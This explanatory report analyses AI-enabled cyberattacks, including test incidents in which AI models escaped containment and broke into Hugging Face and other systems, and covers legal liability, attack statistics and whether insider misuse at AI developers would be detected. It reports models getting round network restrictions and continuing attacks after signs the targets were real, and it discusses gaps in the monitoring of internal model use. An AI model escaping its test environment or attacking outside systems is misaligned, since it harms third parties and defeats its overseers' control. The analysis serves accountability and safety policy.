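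According to the New York Times, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, and the department didn't process them. Submitting a false form may break other rules, but this wasn't a cyberattack because it gave the agents no access to the department's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* briefly describes a separate incident in which a pre-release OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub. Based on that account, this wasn't a cyberattack either.

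A database can easily obscure these distinctions. Like the monitor's entry on CrowdStrike's report, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines several attacks into one entry. It covers those by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models during Irregular's exercises. Counting every wiki edit as a separate attack would instead make the total too high.

### Did the developers carry out these attacks?

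One can argue that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. It supplied the model, set it a hacking task and provided the computers and network it ran on, and nobody else directed the model. If a company trained a burglar, told him to practise on locks and drove him around town, few people would accept that it had nothing to do with his burglaries.

The argument applies differently to the other cases, because an outside tester sometimes did part of what OpenAI did.

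| | Hugging Face | Irregular's exercises | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the model? | OpenAI | The developer | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Who prepared the task? | OpenAI | Irregular and the developer | AISI |
| How did the model reach the internet? | It got round OpenAI's restrictions | Through a connection that a mistake left open | AISI allowed it |

OpenAI supplied the model and chose to run the evaluation without the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service. In later tests, OpenAI found that these protections could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. At AISI, by contrast, Anthropic supplied Mythos 5, but AISI switched off the filters.

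OpenAI set the models a hacking task, but the task was to attack practice software, which explains why they were hacking but not why they targeted Hugging Face. KQED wrote that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not "to leave the building". In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, similarly described the case as a problem of "misspecified goals".

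The claim that OpenAI provided access is the weakest part of the argument, because OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet and they got around its restrictions. AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools.

A company that supplied the model, the task and the access for an attack might still not have intended it. A fireworks company that burns down a barn with a stray test rocket should pay for the damage, but it hasn't committed arson. Whether a developer caused a test attack and should answer for the damage is therefore a separate question from whether anyone at the developer meant it to happen.

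#### Intention

No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its models to break into Hugging Face. The company also had reason not to want this, because a test is invalid if the model steals the answers.

One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and described Hugging Face as an unrelated external service, and others refused to take part. Anthropic initially believed that its own models had made an understandable mistake, because they had been told they were in a simulation. But when it re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and called its behaviour reckless.

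The research model that stopped its attack may have done so by chance. In most of Anthropic's re-runs from that part of the test, it continued the attack.

These findings suggest that the badly connected test was not the only cause, since a better-behaved model might have stopped sooner. But "reckless" describes the model's behavior and is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew what the model was doing.

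#### Recklessness

Recklessness means, roughly, knowing about a serious risk and taking it without a good reason. The evidence that OpenAI was reckless is much stronger than the evidence that it intended the attack. One of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI resumed testing after the security incident in early July. It had a monitoring system that, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running that system on these tests. Two employees had also reportedly warned executives that tests were poorly monitored.

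In OpenAI's defence, it had checked the test environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. If so, the company had warning signs that its decision-makers hadn't connected, which is good evidence of carelessness. Whether it was recklessness depends on what particular managers knew when testing resumed, and that isn't clear from OpenAI's account.

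Ross McKerchar of Sophos described the Hugging Face case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*). This seems to accurately describe what OpenAI needed to fix, but Hugging Face still had to deal with an attacker and would have needed much the same defences against a criminal with a similar agent.

After OpenAI's confirmation on 21 July, testers had less excuse for being surprised. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. AISI's agents started targeting real people on 25 July, in tests with open internet access and no system designed for live monitoring. AISI acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved, but it stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert. Although AISI is part of the British government, this was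 not a state attack, because no official directed the agents at their targets.

#### The role of the testing firm

Meta said its model had reached the internet because of a mistake by Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's approach is the better one for a developer. Irregular may have made the mistake, but a developer that hands over a model without its usual safeguards can check the connection first and watch the logs during the test. Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have done more of this.

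Irregular's statement suggests that the intrusions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly came from a single cause at a supplier the companies shared, rather than from each company making the same mistake independently.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Another clause covers anyone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's advice to clients, argues that a developer could be liable under this clause if it removed a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. The advice notes that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

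Their argument has a gap because the clause requires intentional access as well as recklessness about the damage. Switching off safeguards may show that OpenAI was reckless, but a prosecutor would also need to show that OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers, or persuade a court to treat the model's choices as the company's own.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't quite close this gap:

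- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. He hadn't controlled where each copy went, but he had designed the program to enter other people's machines.
- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a software update had damaged a car's system. Porsche hadn't meant to cause damage, but it had meant to send the update.

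In both cases, somebody intended the access but did not expect the damage, whereas at Hugging Face the access itself was unexpected. The *Morris* case would be a closer match for an incident in which a developer told a model to break into whatever it could find on the internet.

The act also lets victims sue, but only for losses caused by a violation, so they would face the same difficulty over intent. Hugging Face or its customers might find it easier to argue negligence, which requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care. Federal prosecutors have a reason to look at such cases, because a presidential order signed in June tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally, although the order doesn't change what counts as illegal access.

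Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to report incidents, but it might not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the reporting duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had publicly connected a test to Hugging Face.

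### The states and the California lawsuit

State officials have mostly focused on OpenAI's precautions, so they don't have to prove that it meant to hack anyone. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that its model had broken into several networks "without reasonable controls or oversight". Alabama later issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Both documents say that OpenAI "unleashed" the model, which suggests a deliberate release, but they accuse the company of failing to control it.

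California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and the BBC, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is generally an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or other shared rights. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order the company to change its practices.

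Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Attacks by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models during testing partly support that reply. But of the four companies' models, only OpenAI's are known to have bypassed network restrictions and then broken into another company on this scale, so the state had a reason to start with OpenAI.

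The suit's most striking number is an allegation that OpenAI's agents got out of control more than 80 times. Accounts of it differ in ways that matter:

- Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, wrote that agents allegedly "escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorized cyberattacks".
- Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but that the Guardian didn't say what the incidents were.
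- AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI itself acknowledged losing control at least 80 times during testing.

Katz's figure of more than 80 is for "loss of control" incidents involving OpenAI's models, a much broader category than cyberattacks. It could include an agent that reached the internet and read a web page, or one that left a message on a wiki. Even if a court accepts the figure, OpenAI's records of each incident would still be needed to establish how many involved an attack on someone else's systems.

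## What share of attacks each class accounts for

To check a claim such as "criminals carry out 80% of AI-enabled attacks," a reader needs to know what was counted, where the data came from, and how attacks by unknown culprits were treated.

Which class accounts for the most attacks can depend on what is counted. In a hypothetical month with only two attackers, a criminal uses three AI accounts to break into a software company, taking its data and that of 200 of its customers. A state group uses nine accounts to break into four ministries and copies files from each.

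| Unit | Criminal | State group | Criminal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Accounts | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Break-ins | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Organisations that lost data | 201 | 4 | 98% |

All four shares are correct. An AI developer deciding how to monitor its customers might want the share of accounts, while an insurer would care more about the share of organisations that lost data.

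A class's share of the people Anthropic caught misusing Claude may also differ from its share of attacks on a security firm's customers.

Unsolved cases can affect the shares just as much. If investigators blame criminals for 40 of 100 break-ins, blame states for 10 and can't solve the other 50, the criminal share is 80% of solved cases but 40% of all cases. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Leaving out the unsolved cases is fair only if they have a similar mix of culprits to the solved ones. That is doubtful, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies try to go unnoticed.

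### Verizon's figures for all breaches

The best-documented shares come from Verizon's 2026 report, which covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. The report draws on Verizon's own investigations, publicly disclosed cases, and records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, insurers and police. It covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries.

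Outsiders were responsible for 88% of the 22,345 breaches in Verizon's breakdown of actors, and the victims' own staff for 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. Among the external actors, organised criminals appeared in 87% of breaches and state-affiliated groups in 15%, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's report by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. These add up to more than 100% because Verizon can give one breach several labels, as it might if a gang broke into a defence company and then worked with an intelligence service to steal its designs. Verizon uses "organised" for any criminals who work in a systematic, repeatable way, so the 87% isn't limited to large gangs.

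Verizon leaves unknown actors out of its percentages. About 19,700 breaches (88% of 22,345) involved external actors, but Verizon had a known actor type for 16,491, so the type was presumably unknown for roughly 3,200. States' share of external breaches would be about 13% if they carried out none of these and about 29% if they carried out all of them.

Some kinds of breach may also be more likely than others to reach Verizon, and the random error it gives for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, doesn't account for this. Verizon describes its data as "a sample of convenience" and acknowledges that ransomware, which featured in 48% of the breaches, may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. Ransomware gangs often name their victims on public websites to put pressure on them, while intelligence agencies have no reason to do this. The 87% is therefore probably too high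 as an estimate for all breaches, although Verizon also collected data in bulk on some publicly known espionage campaigns, which would have lowered the figure.

Attacks that failed or that nobody noticed are missing too, as are attacks on private individuals that didn't affect an organisation, which include a lot of ordinary fraud. Tony Martin-Vegue, who wrote the report's appendix on how to use its statistics, warns readers not to treat them as probabilities. Ransomware featured in 48% of recorded breaches, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

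The 12% for internal actors includes employees who meant no harm. Verizon recorded 1,750 breaches in which staff made mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person, and 766 in which staff misused their access. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33%. If that proportion holds for all 766, employees who wanted money were behind about 250 breaches, or roughly 1% of all breaches.

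That 1% covers the victims' own employees, not the staff of AI developers. If an AI developer's engineer had used an internal model to steal from a bank, Verizon would probably have counted the theft in its 88%, and nothing would distinguish it from a theft by any other outsider. A test attack would be equally hard to find.

### From all breaches to AI-enabled ones

Verizon's shares cover all breaches, whether or not the attacker used AI. Converting them into shares of AI-enabled breaches requires knowing how often each class uses AI, which nobody has measured. To illustrate with invented rates of AI use, if criminals were behind 85 of 100 breaches and used AI in 20% of them, while states were behind 15 and used AI in 40%, criminals would account for 17 AI-enabled breaches and states for 6. The state share would be 26% instead of 15%.

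Criminals probably account for most AI-enabled breaches of the kind Verizon records. They were involved in 87% of all recorded breaches and states in 15%, so states would have to use AI almost six times as often per breach to match the criminals' total. If criminals used AI in more than about 17% of their breaches, states couldn't match them even by using it in every one of theirs. The argument is weaker for attacks in general, because a great deal of espionage may go undetected.

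The mix of attackers also varies with the type of attack. Espionage was a motive in 13% of all breaches but in 23% of what Verizon calls Basic Web Application Attacks, which are mostly simple break-ins using stolen passwords or unpatched flaws. If attackers used AI mainly for break-ins like these, states' share of AI-enabled breaches could be higher than their share of all breaches in Verizon's data. The data end in October 2025, so they don't cover any change caused by the spread of AI agents in 2026.

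### Anthropic's 832 accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues avoids one of these problems, because everyone in it used AI. The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic produced a summary of what the user had done, matched the activity to techniques in MITRE's catalogue, and calculated a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three components:

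| Component | Maximum points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, and signs from threat intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model that could help with the harm, and an interface such as Claude Code that could automate it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement |

Guru and colleagues add these components together, whereas risk formulas often multiply them, so that a zero for any one makes the total zero. If the components were multiplied, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero for impact and therefore zero overall, even though a developer would want to catch that person early. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Some of the 832 accounts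 may belong to people who never attacked anyone, so the number of accounts isn't a count of attacks.

The attack techniques people ask a model to help with can also differ from the ones that succeed. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system in an earlier version of the data that Anthropic gave to Verizon. But attackers got in through phishing in 16% of the breaches Verizon recorded, the same share as the year before.

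The most widely repeated result is the rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this shows that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic became better at noticing people working inside a victim's network, the average score would rise even if attackers hadn't changed.

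Most of the rise was from low to medium. In the version of the data that Verizon published, which covered 793 users over eleven months, fewer than 1% were rated high or critical. The percentages alone also don't establish that dangerous accounts became more common, because the share rated medium or higher can rise while the number falls. In a hypothetical split where 600 of the 832 accounts came from the first six months and 232 from the second, the number would have fallen from 201 to 130.

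Guru and colleagues have the largest published dataset on people who use AI for cyberattacks, but they don't divide the accounts into criminals, states and activists. They identify one state operation, GTG-1002, and leave the rest anonymous. Readers can't infer these categories from the attackers' skills either. Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, but so did some low-risk users.

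Anthropic could partly answer this question without naming anyone by publishing the number of accounts in each class and the number it couldn't classify. The unclassified group might be the largest, since a request to write malware often gives no clue to whether the user is a thief, a spy or a teenager. Even that result would be useful, because it would show how little readers could rely on any published share.

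### CrowdStrike's 89%

The *2026 Global Threat Report* by the security firm CrowdStrike (2026) found that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased by 89% between 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which is a different claim. An AI-enabled adversary is presumably a group that uses AI for something, so CrowdStrike's count, like the MIT paper's count of ransomware attacks, may include many attacks made without AI.

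Part of the increase could also come from CrowdStrike learning more about the groups it follows. Suppose that in 2024 it knew of two groups that used AI, which together carried out 100 attacks that year and 100 in 2025. In 2025 it discovers that a third group, which carried out 89 attacks in each year, also uses AI. If it counts only the third group's 2025 attacks, the total rises from 100 to 189, or by 89%, although no group attacked more often. CrowdStrike could avoid this by comparing the same groups in both years, but it doesn't state in its chapter on AI whether it did. It does report that most groups that adopted AI increased their number of attacks, so newly identified AI users probably don't account for the whole 89%. This doesn't show that AI caused those groups to attack more.

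The chapter also gives no starting number, so an increase of 89% could be from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. Neither would show what share of all attacks used AI, or who was behind them. The press release misreports another increase as a share. The full report describes a 42% increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited before anyone had publicly disclosed them, but the press release says "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure".

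CrowdStrike's examples include both criminals and states. A criminal group it calls PUNK SPIDER ran scripts written by Gemini to steal passwords from backup software, and FANCY BEAR, its name for APT28, used the LameHug malware. CrowdStrike should be able to count the two classes separately, because its names show which class each group belongs to. Criminal groups are called SPIDER, hacktivists are called JACKAL, and state groups are named after an animal that stands for their country, such as BEAR for Russia and PANDA for China. The naming scheme has no category for an AI developer's staff or for a model that attacks someone during a test.

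### Counting the published cases

Since none of these datasets divides AI-enabled attacks by class, it is tempting to count published cases instead. Anthropic's September 2026 report has six named cases in its section on cyber operations:

| Class | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| External criminals | GTG-50014, GTG-50020, GTG-50021 | 3 |
| Politically motivated individuals | GTG-50029 | 1 |
| State actors | GTG-20006 (probable) | 1 |
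| Sponsor unknown | GTG-10007 | 1 |
| Staff insiders | None | 0 |
| Test attacks | None | 0 |

By this count, criminals account for half of the six cases. But reclassifying one case changes a class's share by about 17 percentage points, and there is good reason to disagree about how to classify at least one. If the students in Hunan were working for the Chinese government, the state share would rise from one in six to one in three.

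The labels don't represent equal amounts of activity either. GTG-50014 covers several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, and Anthropic could reasonably have given each a separate label. Counting affected organisations instead of labels would make the criminal share close to 100%, because one of these affiliates took data from thousands of customers of a single software provider.

The zero counts also depend on what Anthropic chose to include in the report. Its own models had broken into real companies during testing, but it published those incidents separately in July and August, so someone who used only the September report could conclude that test attacks didn't happen. The zero for staff insiders needs more caution, because Anthropic has no equivalent publication about them to check.

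A list of 600 cases chosen for being notable could be just as misleading as a list of six. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 AI-enabled attacks in one year, and that companies publish reports on 1% of those by criminals, 20% of those by states and 5% of those by AI developers' staff.

| Class | Attacks | Share of attacks | Chance that an attack is published | Expected reports | Share of reports |
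|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 900 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 33% |
| States | 90 | 9% | 20% | 18 | 65% |
| Staff | 10 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 2% |

Criminals carry out ten times as many attacks as states, but there are twice as many reports about states. A reader who counted reports would wrongly conclude that states carry out more attacks. Reports about staff of AI developers appear about once every two years, so many years have none.

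Differences like these could easily arise. A company has little reason to write about yet another fraudster who asked for a password-stealing program, but a foreign intelligence service attacking ministries is newsworthy. State groups that analysts have long tracked are also easier to recognise. But governments may ask companies to keep some espionage cases quiet, and Verizon notes that classified breaches are less likely to reach its dataset. We don't know which of these effects is larger.

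If we knew the publication rates, we could correct for them by division. Dividing 9 reports by 1% gives back the 900 criminal attacks, and dividing 18 by 20% gives back the 90 state attacks. But we can't tell from the reports alone what the rates are. If companies had published 10% of criminal attacks instead of 1%, the same 9 reports would mean only 90 criminal attacks, the same number as for states.

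AI developers could supply part of the missing information by publishing how many cases they investigated in each class, along with the few they describe in detail. These counts would correct for their choice of which cases to describe, but not for attackers they never detected. If a developer detects one in ten criminals who misuse its model but only one in fifty spies, a complete list of its investigations would still make spies look five times rarer, relative to criminals, than they are.

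## Whether the lack of reported staff attacks shows that they are rare

As of December 2026, there is no published case of an AI developer's employee or contractor misusing the job's access to attack an outside organisation. It is tempting to conclude that such attacks are rare. The full argument goes like this:

1. Few or no attacks of this kind are on record.
2. If one happened, somebody would probably work out that an employee was responsible.
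3. If somebody worked it out, the public would probably hear about it.
4. Therefore, such attacks are rare.

How strongly the lack of reported staff attacks suggests that they are rare depends on how likely such attacks are to be detected and disclosed. If most would go undetected or undisclosed, the lack of reports is very weak evidence that they are rare.

### Would anyone notice?

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence page, which describes its work against misuse of Claude, doesn't mention employees. This is only weak evidence that nobody monitors them, because a separate security team may do so, and a company has good reason not to tell its staff exactly how it monitors them.

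According to the newsletter SavvyMonk, a risk report by Anthropic described automated checks covering at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code. If the checks fall on prompts at random, there is an 88% chance that they would cover at least one prompt in an attack that took 20. But that prompt might look innocent, and the checks don't cover every way that staff use Claude. An AI supervisor also reviews code edits and commands, and raises about 10,000 alerts a week. Spending five minutes on each alert would take about 20 full-time staff, so Anthropic presumably examines only some of them closely.

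*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post by a former OpenAI researcher who reviewed companies' public statements, is more pessimistic. It advises readers to assume that a company can't see all the ways its models are used internally unless the company specifically says it can. The post calls for companies to log and analyse all internal use. Its main concern is models that deceive their developers, but the same logs would help catch a dishonest engineer.

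Staff may also have access to models that are less likely to raise an alarm. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that insiders may use "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters on public ones. A helpful-only model might agree to break into a hospital's network, whereas a customer who asks Claude to do so may get a refusal and attract an investigator's attention.

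Even a careful investigator might not find the request suspicious, because some employees are paid to make models hack. An engineer who runs thousands of practice attacks a week could add one real company to the list of targets. The most useful check would be whether the model was contacting anything outside the practice computers, but developers often missed this in the test attacks of 2026. Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August, even though nobody had tried to hide it. A dishonest employee would try to hide an attack, and might know which logs to avoid or delete.

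Detection has probably improved since then, because developers have searched their old records and added monitoring. If a hospital published details of a break-in, even long after the attack, a developer could search its logs for matching commands, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face's announcement. But the developer would need a reason to look, and the hospital might not know that an AI developer was involved.

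### Would the public hear about it?

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its engineers used an unreleased model to extort a hospital. Telling the public could lead to lawsuits, state investigations and lost customers, so the developer could dismiss the engineer quietly and hope the hospital never learned who was responsible. Google's four-month delay in disclosing Gemini's intrusions shows that a company may decide an attack on outsiders doesn't warrant an announcement.

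Federal agents arrested the suspect in the OpenAI recording device case less than two weeks after staff found the device, but OpenAI was the alleged victim. A company can report a crime against itself without admitting that it harmed anyone else, so a developer would probably be less willing to disclose an attack by its own staff on a hospital.

An attack by an engineer would also be hard to keep secret, because an internal investigation might involve security staff, lawyers, managers and the engineer's colleagues. As an illustration with invented numbers, if 20 people knew and each had an independent 5% chance of telling a reporter or the authorities within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. Employees of AI developers do talk to reporters. Five people described OpenAI's security problems to Reuters for the story that AsiaOne carried.

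The case could also become public through a prosecution. If police traced the ransom payment to the engineer, they could charge the engineer without the developer's agreement, and a newspaper would almost certainly mention where the engineer worked. But the charges might not mention AI, so the public might learn that someone at an AI company had committed a crime without learning that it was a staff insider attack.

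Victims can also publish their own findings, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose models had attacked it. If an OpenAI employee had directed the models and the company had kept quiet, the public record would probably attribute the intrusion to an unknown outsider.

### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

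- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

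A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain other crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

An ordinary computer crime by an employee would usually fall outside these definitions, as some invented cases illustrate.

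| What the engineer does | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an internal model to steal $40 million from a cryptocurrency exchange | Probably not | Nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| Copies a model's weights and sells them to a gang | Not unless death or injury results | Theft of weights alone isn't enough |
| Directs a model step by step in an attack that causes $2 billion of damage | Arguably not | The engineer is supervising the model |
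| Gives an agent a list of targets and leaves it to cause $2 billion of damage | Probably | Nobody is meaningfully supervising the attack |

Oddly, a developer may not have to report an attack that a criminal closely supervised, because the criminal's supervision could count as "meaningful human oversight". A regulator could reply that the phrase shouldn't cover supervision by the criminal, or that a model used against its developer's wishes has evaded the developer's control. The law doesn't explicitly settle this. An engineer who told a model to hide its activity from the company's monitors might also trigger the clause on deception. That clause doesn't require actual damage, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

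Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident didn't apply and that it was unclear whether the fourth, on deception, did. Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If a break-in affecting dozens of a company's servers doesn't have to be reported, a smaller theft by an employee probably doesn't either.

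OpenAI originally opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't help to explain the lack of reported cases up to now. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives it the same four categories of incident and the same thresholds for catastrophic risk. The main differences are in timing and penalties:

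| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| First annual summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

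Even a reported attack might not become public. Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the annual summaries will contain only anonymised totals. Developers must say in each report whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the states could publish a separate total for such cases. However, that total would include test attacks as well as crimes by staff.

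Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. These summaries are also confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend that they cover insider threats in a separate annex, with details such as how many people can use each model and how the company monitors them. They acknowledge that this goes beyond current industry practice. They also support keeping the annex confidential, since a dishonest employee could use it as a guide. Confidentiality is sensible here, but regulators could then have good evidence about staff misuse while the public still sees none.

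#### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their reports must also concern a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. A web designer who saw a colleague robbing a small bank would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

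SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists, so an employee who reports only to the recipients it lists may alert the government without informing the public. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison of the two acts by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

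### How much zero cases can rule out

A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection and disclosure. It assumes that attacks follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times something happens when events are independent and their average rate is known. The number of house fires in a town each year roughly follows this distribution.

Let λ be the expected number of staff attacks over some period, and let r be the probability that any one of them becomes public as a staff attack. The expected number of public cases is then λr, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−λr). To find an upper bound on λ, set this chance to 5%:

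exp(−λr) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

If λ were higher than 3/r, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no public cases, so 3/r is called a 95% upper bound on λ.

If there is a 0.5 chance that someone discovers an employee was responsible, and then a 0.4 chance that the public finds out, r is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The bound is then 15, so zero public cases would be compatible with an expected 15 attacks. Nobody has measured either probability, so these values are illustrative, and the bound changes a great deal with them.

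| Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure | r | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 150 |

Having no public cases fits a λ of zero better than a λ of 15, so a bound of 15 doesn't mean that 15 attacks probably happened. With r at 0.2, the chance of no public case is 100% if λ is zero, 82% if it is 1 and 37% if it is 5. Someone who initially thought zero and 5 were equally likely should now give zero a probability of about 73%. The lack of public cases is evidence that attacks are rare, but it is fairly weak with these inputs.

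The calculation also assumes that every attack is equally likely to become public, which is unrealistic. If one developer disclosed every staff attack and another disclosed none, zero public cases would limit the expected number of attacks to about 3 at the first but set no limit at the second. An extortionist who contacts the victim is easier to discover than a thief who quietly copies files. Attacks from the past few months may not have had time to become public, so r should be lower for them.

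Developers could make the lack of reports more informative. If they logged all staff use of their models, let outsiders check the logs and promised to publish the number of confirmed attacks, r might be close to 1. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside reviewers need access similar to an employee's to judge how a developer uses its models internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed pilot reviews, but only limited ones.

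### Better reasons to expect few attacks

The best argument that staff attacks are uncommon is that very few people work at AI developers compared with the number who use their models. This argument doesn't depend on the lack of reports. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and 100 million outside users. Even if each employee were ten times as likely as each user to carry out an attack, outside users would carry out 2,000 times as many attacks as staff.

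Employees are also probably less likely to attack than outsiders. The employer knows an employee's real name and address, and has probably checked their background. A criminal with a stolen API key may be in a country that won't extradite them, while the FBI can arrest an engineer in San Francisco. The engineer would also risk losing a well-paid job. An employee determined to rob a bank might prefer an ordinary public account, because using an internal model would link the crime to a small group of colleagues, and they would then be acting as an external criminal.

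These deterrents have limits. Prosecution deters only people who expect to be caught, and that expectation depends partly on the monitoring discussed above. A foreign government could offer an employee a lot of money and a safe place to live, or threaten their relatives. Delaney and colleagues include collaboration with governments and criminal organisations among the insider threats that developers should consider.

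Staff attacks are probably a very small share of all AI-enabled cyberattacks. A claim about their share is easier to defend than one about their absolute number. If outsiders carried out 20,000 attacks in a year, ten staff attacks would be only about 0.05% of the total, but they would still be a serious problem for the companies that employed the attackers.

### Rare attacks can still do great harm

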